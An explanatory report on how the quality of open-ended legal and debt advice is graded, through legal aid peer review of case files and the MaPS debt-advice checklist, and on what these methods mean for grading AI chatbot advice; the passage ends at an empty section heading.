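# Grading the quality of open-ended expert advice given by AI systems

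## What it means to grade advice

Open-ended expert advice is a free-text answer to a person's own problem, where several answers can be good. A lawyer gives it when a tenant brings in an eviction notice, and a debt adviser gives it to someone who has to repay six creditors from one wage. Grading such advice means judging how good it was in a way that another competent person could check and would mostly agree with. Doctors and lawyers have graded their colleagues' work like this for decades.

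The public now takes the same problems to AI systems. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the legal think tank JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026) reports that 16.3% of those 1,428 had used a chatbot for help with their dispute. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% use AI for personal finance, and that 61% of those users ask it to suggest what they should do. Among the minority who had sought debt advice in the past year, nearly half had used AI. Neither survey measured the quality of the replies.

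### A question with no answer key

One person in the JUSTICE study had heard from a bailiff, an agent who collects debts after a court order. The debt was council tax, the local tax on homes, for a property the person had left months earlier. They asked the chatbot for "a script for me to say on the phone".

In England council tax builds up day by day, and a tenant normally stops owing it once they have moved out and the tenancy has ended. So this person might owe nothing, a few weeks, or the whole bill. One good reply is a phone script in which the person asks which dates and address the debt covers, asks for the date of the court order, and doesn't yet promise to pay. Another says the call can wait and drafts a short letter to the council with proof of the moving date, because the council can correct the bill and take the case back from the bailiff. A third asks whether the person rented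 or owned the place before drafting anything. These replies have almost no wording in common, and an examiner whose answer key included all three would still mark down an adviser who opened by explaining that a bailiff collecting council tax cannot normally force a way into a home on a first visit, which may be what a frightened person most needs to hear.

The key would also be valid for only one place and date. Scotland has different officers and a different court procedure for the same tax. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a report for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, lists out-of-date law and law from the wrong jurisdiction among the public's worries about AI tools.

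Some answers are still better than others. A script in which the caller offers £50 a month to keep the bailiff calm is bad advice for someone who may owe nothing. Grading depends on competent readers agreeing about what a good reply must do and avoid, which they can often do without agreeing on a single best reply.

### The parts of advice

It helps to take advice apart, because each part can fail while the others hold up.

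| Part of the advice | In the council tax case |
|---|---|
| Finding out the facts | When did the person move? Did they rent or own? Does the council know they left? |
| Stating the rules | Who owes council tax, for which days, and what a bailiff may do |
| Applying the rules | Whether this person owes this bill, and how sure anyone can be on the facts so far |
| Setting out options | Dispute the bill, pay the part that is due, ask for time |
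| Giving next steps | Whom to contact first, with which papers, by when |
| Explaining | Wording that a nervous person can follow, and use on the phone |

A reply can state the rules correctly and still mislead someone if it misses a key fact, such as that they owned the property all along. *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance* (Sherr and Paterson, 2008) reprints the form that reviewers use for civil legal aid files in England and Wales. It has separate questions on how legally correct the advice was and how appropriate it was to the client's instructions, as well as questions on fact-gathering, completeness and timing. Clarity should also be graded separately. One participant in the JUSTICE study pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language", though the law in the email may have been entirely correct.

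People who look for faults in AI advice tend to check some parts more closely than others. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* collects incidents in which chatbots gave poor legal help. Its list of faults covers wrong rules, wrong jurisdictions, invented cases and hotlines, irrelevant material, and simplification that drops an important caution. Apart from a catch-all for anything else harmful, the list has no entry for failing to ask a necessary question. That omission is easy to make because a missing question leaves no text to mark as wrong.

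### Four kinds of evidence

An evaluator can use the record of the work, the client's opinion, simulated clients (actors or programs that present a prepared problem) and client outcomes. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) used all four to compare publicly funded advice work by solicitors' firms and by not-for-profit agencies staffed mostly by non-lawyers in England and Wales between 1997 and 1999.

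To grade the record of the work, experienced solicitors read closed case files and marked them. This method is called peer review, which means that trained practitioners grade the files of a practitioner in the same field. It became the basis of the legal aid scheme, and the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Process Document v.8* (2026) reports more than 6,600 reviews under that scheme since 2005. Debt advice has its own scheme, built around a checklist. A file covers a case from beginning to end, but it may leave things out. If it contains no note of a warning, the adviser may have forgotten either to give the warning or to write it down.

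To gather clients' opinions, Moorhead and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and got 867 usable replies. Clients know whether the adviser listened and kept them informed, but they are poorly placed to know whether the advice was right. The researchers say that client views reveal very little about that.

The simulated clients visited 45 organisations without announcing themselves. Because each actor brought the same facts to every adviser, differences in the advice came from the advisers. However, the team had to leave out welfare benefits and immigration, because a busy adviser would probably have rung the government office during the interview and exposed the actor.

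The outcome data covered 82,705 closed cases and recorded whether the client had, for instance, received a lump sum, gained a regular payment, kept a property or avoided action by a creditor. None of these four results occurred in more than 13% of either group's cases. Much advice helps people without producing a result that can be counted, so an evaluator who relies on outcomes learns little about most clients.

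On three of the four kinds of evidence, the non-lawyers did better. Reviewers rated 41% of the non-lawyers' files above basic competence, against 24% of the solicitors'. The non-lawyers' clients more often rated the service excellent or very good (76% against 70%, a gap of only borderline significance after controlling for other influences), and the non-lawyers won concrete results more often. But the simulated clients met more problems at the non-lawyer agencies, although the difference was not statistically significant. Moorhead and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that the simulated clients saw only the first interview, which volunteers often handled, while the files mainly came from specialist staff. Both findings can be true, but a study that used only simulated clients might have ranked the two groups the other way.

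### Structure, process and outcome

The standard way to sort such evidence comes from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) divides it into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting in which care takes place, including the staff's qualifications, the equipment and the organisation. Process is the care itself, meaning what the practitioner asked, concluded and did. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery or death.

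All three also apply to advice. For a law firm, structure means training and supervision, while for an AI system it means the model, the legal sources it can search and its operator's instructions. Structure is easy to inspect, but Donabedian warned that its connection with process or outcome is often not well established. A chatbot with access to a good legal database may still give poor advice.

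Advice could instead be graded by its outcomes, which Donabedian called "the ultimate validators" of quality. He also gave several reasons for caution, which apply fully to advice. Outcomes depend on more than the quality of care or advice. For example, a council may drop a bill for its own reasons, and a well-advised client with no defence still loses. Some outcomes take years to appear, and a poor average result does not show which step went wrong.

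A further difficulty with chatbots is that their advice may have had little to do with a good outcome, such as a user clearing their debts, because users often consult other sources too. In the JUSTICE study, people who had used a chatbot drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. Among people in the FCA survey who used AI when choosing a financial product, between 14% and 25% said they had followed its suggestion, depending on the product, and most compared it with other information.

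Most graders therefore judge process, meaning whether the adviser did what a competent adviser would have done with the same information. Files and simulated clients both supply evidence about process. Client opinion can be evidence of process or outcome. Donabedian counted satisfaction among the outcomes, while surveys like the one by Moorhead and colleagues mostly cover how the adviser behaved. Donabedian conceded that judgements of process are "less stable and less final" than measured outcomes, but thought they may answer the more relevant question. That seems right for advice, though someone still has to check later that highly graded advice is better for clients.

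### Criteria, ratings and two tests of a score

A criterion is one thing that good advice does or avoids, stated so that a grader can check it. Two examples are "tells the person to find out which dates the bill covers" and "does not advise payment before checking whether the person owes the money". A rubric is the full set of criteria for a case and the rules for marking them. An overall rating is the grader's judgement of the advice as a whole, and is not calculated from the criteria.

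Evaluators often want to grade both the parts of the advice and the whole because, as Donabedian pointed out, one vital error can make care disastrous even when most of its parts are good. Suppose a reply about a council tax bill meets five of six criteria but fails the sixth by encouraging the person to let the bailiff in. Once inside, the bailiff can list belongings for sale. The average mark of 83% is too high for a reply with that error. In the Scottish version of peer review, as Sherr and Paterson describe it, reviewers set the overall mark by professional judgement instead of averaging.

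The usefulness of these scores depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when the grader or the occasion changes. Validity is how far a score measures what people use it to measure. A rubric that counted the statutes in a reply would be extremely reliable, but it would be nearly useless as a measure of how good the advice is.

Donabedian reports a study of hospital care in which two judges sorted cases into two classes. They agreed on 78% of the cases at first and on 92% after they had discussed their disagreements. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, which is why researchers prefer measures that correct for chance. The higher agreement after discussion may only mean that one judge persuaded the other.

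The same research team rejected the usual remedy for disagreement, which is to write more detailed criteria. They argued that such criteria force different cases into a rigid framework, so any gain in reliability brings a loss of validity. This is a strong objection for open-ended advice, because a rubric that is specific enough becomes an answer key again, and an adviser who gives a good but unexpected answer again loses marks. But loose criteria leave each grader to apply their own standards. Donabedian could not settle the matter because he knew of no study that had directly compared detailed with loose instructions. In the partial figures he had, the loosest method produced about the same agreement as a much more directive one, once the judges had reviewed their differences.

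### How a chatbot's answer differs from a solicitor's file

Donabedian worried about whether a reviewer of medical notes is "rating the record or the care provided". This difficulty disappears with a chatbot because the transcript contains all the advice it gave. If a warning is missing from the transcript, the chatbot did not give it. But the transcript contains only what the person chose to type about their situation, so it won't show whether they owned the empty property unless somebody asked.

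Noticing missing facts matters more for a chatbot than for a solicitor because the chatbot often has only one exchange. A solicitor may work on a case for months, and a fact missed in the first interview can turn up in a later letter. A chatbot with a single reply has to either ask its question and stop or cover the possibilities ("if you rented, then..."). Graders need to decide in advance how to treat a reply that is mainly a good question.

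The system also rarely acts for the client. Solicitors write to the council and negotiate, whereas a chatbot usually drafts the letter and leaves the person to send it. The legal aid form has a part on the work that followed the advice, and most of it doesn't apply to a chatbot. Next steps and clear explanation carry more weight in a chatbot's advice because the client has to do everything else.

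The largest difference is that a solicitor advises a given client on a given day only once, whereas anyone can put the same question to a chatbot repeatedly and get different answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions drawn from real cases. The leading models of that time sometimes gave different answers about which party should win, even when the setting that controls randomness was at zero.

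Those models are now old, and later work on financial advice is more reassuring. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), asking the same question twice changed the share of savings that models recommended putting into stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, while changing only the client's answer about risk changed it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. Free text can vary in more ways than a percentage, though. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) traced most of the variation in its recommendations to the model writing new advice, and less to the later step of converting that advice into numbers.

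Wording can also keep a grader from noticing that two answers conflict. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two answers from one recent model on whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. One answer listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on the site's domain. The other presented encryption as the only guarantee. Both scored 9 or above for quality. A grade for one reply therefore covers only one of the many replies the model could give, and two clients can get conflicting advice even when the average grade is high.

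## How peer reviewers grade legal aid files

The Legal Aid Agency pays solicitors' firms and advice agencies ("providers") in England and Wales to help people who cannot afford a lawyer. It checks their work by peer review of closed case files, and a failing grade puts a provider in breach of its contract. The current rules, set out in the agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026), date from August 2026 and cover crime, family, housing, immigration and asylum, and mental health.

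### From file request to report

The agency normally reviews each provider every three to five years, or sooner if a contract manager has doubts about the work or the provider has failed before. Reviewers never learn the reason for a review, and the agency makes sure they also see providers it has no worries about. Paterson explains in *The Peer Review Process* that reviewers who expected to find only bad firms would read the files with that bias.

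The agency picks cases at random from those the provider has recently closed, and the provider cannot choose or swap files. The provider must send everything on each case, including linked files and standard leaflets, and must not amend the files after the request arrives. It also receives a list of reviewers in its field and has two weeks to declare conflicts of interest. A reviewer who once worked for the provider, or has recently acted against it, is excluded. Reviewers do not normally assess providers in their own region, because the two may compete for clients. The agency then assigns the review at random among the remaining reviewers.

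The reviewer works down the list until they have marked 12 files, then writes a report. The agency expects the whole job to take up to 14 hours, or a little over an hour per file.

### The criteria sheet

For each file, the reviewer fills in a criteria sheet. Every sheet covers the information the adviser gained, the advice based on it, and the steps taken afterwards. The housing sheet, the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026), has 26 items. In the items on communication, the reviewer judges, for example, how well the adviser identified the problem the client came with and how effectively they gathered further facts. The items on advice cover the same points as the form that Sherr and Paterson reprint, from legal correctness to timing, and also whether the adviser updated the advice as the case developed. The longest part covers the work that followed, such as instructing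 experts and pointing the client to other services, and ends with whether the adviser prejudiced the client in any way.

The reviewer marks most items from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and answers Yes or No to a few, including the one on prejudice. Most items can also be marked as not applicable. The reviewer then gives the file one overall mark from 1 to 5.

The housing sheet does not mention housing law. The crime sheet, *Peer Review of Criminal Files (2026)*, is more specific. Its 30 items cover a case from the police station to a possible appeal, including particular pieces of advice such as the likely sentence and the reduction for an early guilty plea. Criminal cases tend to pass through the same stages, which probably makes such a list easier to write than one for housing, where clients' problems range from eviction notices to leaking roofs.

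The housing law is in a separate guide, the Legal Aid Agency's *Improving Your Quality in Housing* (2026), which reviewers wrote from the faults they kept finding. One of its 33 questions is whether the adviser of a tenant facing eviction for rent arrears asked if the property was in disrepair. If it was, the tenant may have a counterclaim against the landlord, which an adviser who never asked will have missed. With the guide, a reviewer knows what the general item on fact-gathering requires in such a case.

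The agency replaced all its criteria sheets in August 2026. *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets* (2026) tells reviewers to judge work by the standard in force when the provider did it, so some reviews will need both the old and new sheets.

### The five ratings

After marking the files, the reviewer gives the provider a single rating for its work in that field, on the same scale used for each file. A provider needs a 3 or better to meet its contract.

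| Rating | What the reviewer typically finds across the files |
|---|---|
| 1. Excellence | Every client got correct and full advice, fitted to their circumstances. The provider shows deep knowledge and excellent tactics, and nothing needs major improvement. |
| 2. Competence Plus | Clients got correct and full advice, fitted to their circumstances, and the provider took the initiative. |
| 3. Threshold Competence | The advice is adequate but not always extensive, and may leave out problems linked to the one the client brought. Communication is sometimes limited. |
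| 4. Below Competence | The advice is inadequate, and the provider ran some cases without reasonable skill, care and diligence. Communication is sometimes poor. |
| 5. Failure in Performance | The provider ran cases in general without reasonable skill, care and diligence. Communication is often poor, and there is at least one major or complete failure. |

None of these indicators determines a rating on its own. The main difference between a 3 and a 2 is completeness. According to the agency's guide for criminal lawyers, *Improving Your Quality in Crime* (2026), reviewers often find advice that is correct but could have been more comprehensive. Files with this problem are rarely rated poor, but it can make the difference between a 3 and a 2. Ratings 4 and 5 differ partly in frequency, with "some cases" becoming "cases in general" and "sometimes" becoming "often". The lower ratings therefore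 describe how a provider performs over many cases, and they would need rewording before anyone could apply them to a single piece of advice.

Sherr and Paterson report the ratings from 580 reviews carried out from April 2005 onwards. They warn that the 205 crime reviews among them were not a random sample, because many covered firms that handled very expensive cases and probably did better work than most. The second column of figures excludes the crime reviews.

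| Rating | All 580 reviews | The 375 reviews outside crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (4%) | 21 (6%) |
| 2 | 211 (36%) | 108 (29%) |
| 3 | 263 (45%) | 183 (49%) |
| 4 | 78 (13%) | 60 (16%) |
| 5 | 4 (1%) | 3 (1%) |

Without crime, the share of failing providers rises from 14% to 17%. Only 28 of the 580 ratings were a 1 or a 5, so in practice reviewers sorted providers into three groups. In immigration, 14 of 49 providers failed, compared with 8 of 51 in debt (which the scheme then covered) and 1 of 34 in welfare benefits. These numbers are small, and the gaps may partly reflect stricter or gentler marking, since each field has its own reviewers.

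### Why there is no formula

The reviewer rates the provider using professional judgement. The Legal Aid Agency prescribes no formula and says reviewers do not simply average the marks on the files.

An average mark would hide badly handled files. Suppose one provider has ten files marked 2 and two marked 5, while another has six marked 2 and six marked 3. Both average 2.5, but the first provider failed two clients badly, while the second gave every client in the sample a competent service. The agency holds that every client is entitled to competent work, so good work in some files "will not necessarily balance poor work in others". The Legal Action Group, a charity that publishes guidance for legal aid lawyers, warns them that one or two poor files can be enough for a provider to fail.

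Reviewers also consider why the poor files were poor. If both files marked 5 came from an unsupervised trainee, the trainee's other clients have probably fared badly too. If an experienced lawyer misread one date, the reviewer has less reason to worry about the files outside the sample. An average mark doesn't reflect this difference.

The Legal Action Group's handbook describes a further test, in which reviewers ask themselves whether they would send a friend or relative to the provider. If not, the provider fails. The question is crude, but it makes reviewers think about the worst service a client might get as well as the typical service.

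However, nobody can tell from the marks how the reviewer reached the rating. The agency accepts this and says that the completed sheets are not meant to show how the reviewer's judgement developed. The report must show that, with examples from the files, so that a provider can see why the rating was no higher or lower. The agency also calls the rating the shared view of all the reviewers in that field, but only one of them has read the files, so this holds only if their training and the later checks work.

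### Major concerns and other concerns

The report lists major concerns separately from other concerns. Major concerns influence the rating most and may take it below competence. They include ignorance of the law or procedure, missed deadlines, acting despite a conflict of interest, and neglecting the needs of a mentally ill client. A failure to advise may be as serious as bad advice. Other concerns, such as advice that could have been clearer or a file that departs from standard procedure, affect the client less immediately.

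The same fault can be major in one file and minor in another, depending on its effect on the client. Inappropriate language is normally a minor concern, but it can be serious if it misleads the client. In the Legal Aid Agency's crime guide, forgetting to advise on an appeal once, where the appeal would probably have failed anyway, may not be a major concern, but forgetting routinely probably is. A provider is below competence or worse if it gives no advice on appeal to a client who has just lost a trial.

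### Who checks the reviewer

A senior reviewer or the Independent Expert, who oversees the reviewers from outside the agency, validates 20% of the reports that give a 3, and every 4 or 5 before it becomes final. Reports that give a 1 or a 2 go straight to the provider. The validator checks that the reviewer followed the process and that the comments support the rating. Validators do not see the files, so they can catch a report that contradicts itself, but not a consistent report based on a misreading of the file.

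Other countries handle reviewers' reports differently. According to Paterson, a committee in Scotland goes through the reports and often questions the lawyer about particular files before it settles the grade. South Africa sends the report unchecked to the provider, who has two chances to object.

The Independent Expert also compares each reviewer's ratings with those of the rest of the panel. If a reviewer's ratings are unusual, the Expert may question them, look at their earlier ratings or ask for a separate review. Random allocation makes it less likely that a reviewer's ratings are unusually harsh only because they were given weak firms. But the comparison works poorly for reviewers who do few reviews. Sherr and Paterson report that by late 2006 the 98 reviewers of civil work had done about ten reviews each on average, and some had done only one. About a fifth of those providers failed,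 so a typical reviewer would have failed two. A reviewer who had failed four might have been harsh or might have been given weaker firms.

A provider that gets a 4 or a 5 has 28 days to contest it, and must send the original files back with its objections. The original reviewer considers the objections first and discusses any they reject with a senior reviewer. Together they uphold or revise the rating. Sherr and Paterson report that providers had contested 86 ratings by December 2006, of which reviewers raised 15 and left 71 unchanged.

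About one challenge in six succeeded, so the first ratings contained real mistakes. The other 71 ratings were unchanged, but this is weaker evidence that they were right, because the reviewers were reconsidering their own work. The Legal Action Group says that a challenge rarely succeeds unless the reviewer missed something on the file or the provider can prove an error of law or procedure. If so, the process mostly corrects slips rather than revising the reviewer's judgement of quality.

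Providers cannot contest a rating of 3 or better. According to the Legal Action Group's handbook, the agency reasons that only professional pride would be at stake. That makes sense for managing contracts, but it is a one-sided check on accuracy, because no provider would complain that a rating was too generous, and the best ratings are not validated either.

Providers with a confirmed 4 usually face a second review about six months later. A different reviewer, who doesn't know why the provider was selected, marks a new random set of files, all opened and closed since the first rating became final. A second failing grade is a fundamental breach of contract. The Legal Action Group notes that providers quite often go from a 4 to a 2. Some will have improved their advice. Others may have learned what to write down, or been luckier with the files or the reviewer, and a single new rating can't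 distinguish between these explanations.

### Grading the record or the advice

Providers who contest a rating complain most often that the reviewer gave them no credit for good advice. A solicitor who explained everything well on the telephone but wrote only one line about it may get a worse mark than a mediocre solicitor who wrote a long letter. The Legal Aid Agency's crime guide says that reviewers can assess only advice recorded in the file, and that they are often frustrated when they suspect the advice was good but cannot reward it.

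The scheme's main reply is that the record is part of the service. Clients forget what a lawyer told them, especially when they are frightened. The crime guide gives the example of clients who face strong evidence, accept firm advice in the meeting, and later go back to denying everything. A plain letter repeating the advice makes this less likely. A good file also passes the "pick-up" test, which means a colleague could take over the case and understand what has happened and what remains to be done.

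The reply is convincing about letters to the client, who is worse off without one, but less so about a lawyer's own notes, since a client whose lawyer sees the case through may lose nothing if those notes are brief. It also changes the meaning of the rating. The crime guide says the most common major concern is a failure to show that the client received appropriate advice, particularly by confirming it in writing at the start, so a criminal lawyer's rating depends heavily on written communication as well as legal skill.

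Another defence of grading files is that the alternatives are less practical. Sherr and Paterson point out that an observer may arrive at court to find every hearing postponed, that clients may not want a stranger at the interview, and that judges have shown little interest in assessing lawyers. Reviewers found enough in criminal files to grade them, though sceptics had expected too little.

When a file lacked information on a point, one reviewer in a Scottish pilot always marked that point as impossible to assess, while another gave a pass if nothing seemed to depend on it. In England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent PR Process Document*, in the version that applied until August 2026, allowed an X for insufficient information. Under the same version, reviewers of criminal files were not to give a low mark for missing instructions if the provider had made a proper effort to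 get them. The new housing and crime sheets have no X. The housing sheet covers how well the adviser has "taken and recorded" the client's instructions, and the crime sheet has a separate item for the record of instructions. The agency now grades record-keeping openly, which is more honest than letting it affect the other marks unnoticed.

A file can also make the advice look better than it was, and the scheme does less about this. A reviewer can see that a letter is clear, but usually not whether the client understood it. The crime guide does include long standard letters with no advice on the client's own case among the things it criticises most harshly. But it also says reviewers are trained not to impose their own judgement unless the advice was clearly wrong, because only the original caseworker knew the client's character and the local practices. This is fair to the caseworker, but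 it lets through advice that was defensible and still not very good.

### What carries over to AI transcripts

A chatbot's transcript is a complete record of its advice, so graders need no X. They also have less reason to give the adviser the benefit of the doubt. A solicitor may have known things about the client that they didn't record in the file, whereas a chatbot had only the conversation and whatever its operator or stored memory supplied. Graders should see that material too, and can then be stricter than legal aid reviewers about advice that is merely defensible.

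The items on identifying the problem, gathering facts, legal correctness, fit to the client and completeness can also be used to grade AI advice, but most of those on later work cannot. The question about prejudice can be used too, and it lets graders record serious harm whatever the other marks are. The item on fit needs care. The Legal Action Group's handbook says that a letter explaining repossession for both tenants and owner-occupiers would not impress a reviewer, who expects only the information that applies. A grader who applied that standard would penalise a chatbot that sensibly covers both possibilities because it can reply only once.

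The case against averaging is at least as strong for AI. A system that advises 100,000 people and seriously misleads 2% of them has harmed 2,000 people, however good its other answers are. When reviewers look for the cause of poor files in a law firm, they may find that one unsupervised trainee handled them all. An AI system's answers all come from the same source, so an evaluator has to look for what the bad ones have in common, such as a question about Scottish law or a fact that the person left out.

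The checks on graders transfer well, and some can be stronger. Graders don't need to know which system wrote an answer, just as reviewers don't know why a provider is under review. Short transcripts also let a validator read the advice itself along with the report on it. Because no contract depends on a pass or fail, an evaluator can reopen generous marks as readily as harsh ones. Someone would have to look for the generous marks deliberately, since developers have as little reason as law firms to complain about a mark that is too high.

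## How assessors grade debt advice against a checklist

In publicly funded debt advice, assessors mark each case against up to 25 separate standards, whereas a legal aid reviewer reads the files and rates them by judgement. The score is the percentage of applicable standards that the adviser met. The Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), a government body and the largest funder of free debt advice in England, uses this scheme to check the organisations it pays to advise people ("providers"). By law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve MaPS's standards and, at least every three years, review how MaPS enforces them. The first review, the FCA's *Findings and Recommendations from a Review into the appropriateness of the Standards* (2024), gives a detailed and fairly critical account of the marking.

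### What the assessor looks for

The assessor works from the case record, a call recording or a webchat transcript. The table shows four standards at the core of the advice, as worded until April 2026. The right-hand column summarises the evidence assessors were to look for under MaPS's *The Money and Pension Service Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024).

| Standard | Evidence that the adviser met it |
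|---|---|
| "Identify any emergency or urgent issues" | The adviser took steps to find out whether there were any, and considered those they found |
| "Request information about the consumer's financial and personal circumstances" | The adviser asked about income, spending, assets, debts, whether the client really owes them, key dates, action taken so far and expected changes |
| "Be impartial and accurate" | The advice follows current law and regulation, serves the client's interests and takes full account of their circumstances |
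| Provide "relevant information, options, and next steps" | The adviser identified every available option, advised fully on the suitable ones and explained who would do what |

A separate standard covers the advantages and disadvantages of each suitable option and the reasons for ruling out the others. Assessors can also accept evidence that the guidance doesn't list.

Other standards matter much less to most clients. One covers telling clients about digital tools on the websites of MaPS and its providers, and another covers explaining how the provider handles personal data. Four prohibit things such as selling financial products or taking improper payments, and the assessor marks these as met unless something in the case suggests otherwise. Almost any honest adviser passes these four, and a chatbot that gave no useful advice would pass them too.

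Some standards are much harder to meet than they look. For example, an adviser fails the standard on the client's circumstances by missing any one of a long list of facts, from dependent children to the value of the car. The FCA found that advisers failed this standard in 64% of cases. That figure doesn't show in how many of those cases the adviser missed something important, because overlooking the car gets the same mark as overlooking a court hearing.

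Words such as "accurate" and "relevant" also left assessors room to disagree, so MaPS wrote a longer toolkit in 2023. MaPS's *Advice Assessor Toolkit Testing Briefing* (2023) gives the example of a standard that requires "sufficient" advice. MaPS defines this as enough advice for the client to make informed decisions and understand the next steps, which adds little to the standard itself. The list that follows is more useful because an assessor can check a case against it. It includes the consequences of not paying, what happens next in the debt process and, where relevant, court action. MaPS expected the toolkit to reduce disagreement on complex cases but not to end it.

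### The four results

The assessor chooses one of four results for each standard that applies. Suppose a client has received court papers with a deadline for replying, and the assessor is marking the standard on urgent issues.

| Result | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Evidence that the adviser met every part of the standard | The adviser asked about court papers and dealt with the deadline |
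| Not met, without impact | Too little evidence that the adviser met the standard, and no sign of an effect on the client | The adviser never asked, but the client had already replied |
| Not met, with impact but no loss | An effect on the client, without financial loss or harm | The adviser has to ring back so that the client can still reply in time |
| Not met, with detriment | Actual financial loss or harm | The client misses the deadline and has to pay extra court costs |

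The third result, "not met with impact", also covers losses that someone can still prevent. Under the November 2023 toolkit, an assessor gives this result when they expect the provider to put something right. The FCA saw no evidence that MaPS centrally tracked whether the correction worked.

These distinctions don't affect the score. The provider loses one mark whether a client loses money or never hears about a budgeting tool. The FCA recommended giving more weight to failures that harm people. Weighting all failures equally is also a problem when scoring AI advice.

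The assessor also marks a standard as not met when the record has too little detail to judge the advice. A "not met" mark can therefore mean either that the advice was bad or that it was good but poorly recorded, and the FCA wanted a separate mark for inadequate records.

Assessors found detriment in only two of 977 cases between February and September 2023, and providers reported four more from outside the scheme. The FCA pointed to possible explanations for the low count other than safe advice. MaPS counted only actual financial loss, which excludes distress, lost opportunities and debts that last longer than they should. Assessors saw cases about a month after the advice ended, often too early for a loss to appear. Providers also chose which files to submit, and the sample excluded clients who gave up halfway.

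### How the scheme developed

Until March 2022, MaPS relied on the Debt Advice Peer Assessment scheme, in which assessors marked case files and reported on them. MaPS (2022) announced that it would not buy a direct replacement and would develop a new framework with the providers.

The ten-month test that followed was mainly meant to get providers and independent assessors to mark cases the same way. MaPS's *Calibration Guidance* (2022) gave providers a working target of meeting 80% of the standards, with minimal detriment. *Let's Talk MaPS Standards* (Still, 2023) reports that independent assessors marked 1,382 cases from 11 providers, and that all 11 providers reached the target. MaPS reissued its guidance three times during the test. The FCA later recommended checking whether 80% was the right threshold and whether it led to good results for clients.

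Formal scoring began in February 2023 under new contracts, which let MaPS take back funding from a provider that misses the target. The contracts raised the target to 83% in February 2024 and 85% a year later. Recognising Excellence, a company that had marked cases during the test, won the contract to assess all MaPS services from April 2023 (MaPS, 2023). MaPS had already outsourced the independent assessment of debt advice since it began in 2019.

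MaPS rewrote the standards for 2026, and there are now ten main standards instead of eleven. They apply from 1 April, according to *The new MaPS Standards* (Portus, 2026). Accuracy and impartiality are now separate. Under the old wording, a failed mark didn't show whether the adviser had been wrong or biased. New toolkits set out the minimum needed to meet each standard.

The marking changed more slowly. According to MaPS's *Customer Experience and Quality March 2026 Update* (2026), providers had no cases to submit for assessment in April, and the existing result categories would stay until a new online system arrived in July. MaPS was considering categories that separate financial from wider detriment, and actual from likely detriment. From May, each provider's sample was to reflect its mix of telephone, face-to-face and online advice.

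MaPS's *Customer Experience and Quality April 2026 Update* (2026) adds that a wider definition of detriment is already in the standards but would not apply to cases before July. Even then, it would not change the scores, because a failed standard counts the same with or without detriment. MaPS had also put off random sampling, which the FCA had recommended two years earlier. The lack of random sampling is the more serious gap, because a high score on files that the provider picked is weak evidence about the rest. The FCA's next review is due by January 2027.

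### A calibration session

The scheme uses double marking. The provider marks a case first, and then the independent assessor marks it without seeing the provider's marks. The assessor's score counts unless the provider wins an appeal.

The two sides compare their marks in a calibration session, so that they apply the same standard in future. Under the 2022 guidance, the MaPS quality manager responsible for the provider went through both sets of marks beforehand and picked cases to discuss, such as those where the totals differed, the two sides disagreed on several standards, or either had found detriment. Everyone reviewed these cases against the latest guidance before the meeting.

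At the session, the provider and the independent assessor each explained their marks. A technical expert then set out how to score the case, and MaPS circulated the agreed scores afterwards with any lessons for the guidance. If the discussion revealed a problem for the client, MaPS followed it up with the provider.

By the time of the FCA's review, calibration sessions dealt with recurring disagreements, and disputes about single cases went to appeal. From May 2026, MaPS sent questions that depend on the facts of a single case back to calibration.

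Agreement after a session is weak evidence that the marks are right. MaPS writes the guidance and chairs the meeting, so providers are mainly learning MaPS's reading of the standards. This is useful for consistency, but providers would learn a mistaken reading just as well.

Appeals are a slightly better test. Providers appealed against 474 of the 24,260 marks given between February and September 2023. MaPS had decided 375 of these appeals by the time of the review, and upheld 70 at least in part. The wording of the standards caused some of the disputes. The two standards that providers appealed most often both cover next steps, so one omission could mean failing both. Under another, advisers "may also deliver" certain kinds of help, but assessors treated this as a requirement. As in legal aid, appeals seldom test marks that are too generous.

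### The same total from different marks

During the test period, MaPS accepted a difference of up to 5% between the provider's overall score and the independent one. When all 25 standards apply to a case, each is worth 4 percentage points, so the totals can differ by at most one standard. But the provider and the independent assessor can disagree almost without limit about which standards the adviser failed and still be within the tolerance.

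| Standard | Provider's mark | Independent mark |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent issues | Met | Not met |
| Accuracy | Met | Not met |
| Explaining data protection | Not met | Met |
| Mentioning digital tools | Not met | Met |
| The other 21 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | **92%** | **92%** |

In this invented case, the provider and the independent assessor give the same score, but the provider saw a competent adviser who skipped two formalities, while the independent assessor saw wrong advice to someone with an emergency. At a score of 80%, each assessor marks five of the 25 standards as failed, so they could disagree on as many as ten standards and still reach the same total.

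Averaging over many cases can hide more marking errors. If the provider marks one case 8 points too high and another 8 points too low, the errors cancel out in its average.

The published results are consistent with this. Still reports that in May 2023 the average difference between providers and independent assessors was only 1.6%, well inside the tolerance. In the same month they differed most on accuracy and on support for vulnerable clients, where agreement is especially important, but Still gives no rate of agreement for either. MaPS wisely let its managers pursue a serious disagreement even when the totals were close, since the tolerance alone would not have caught it.

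### Bureaucracy and the case for checklists

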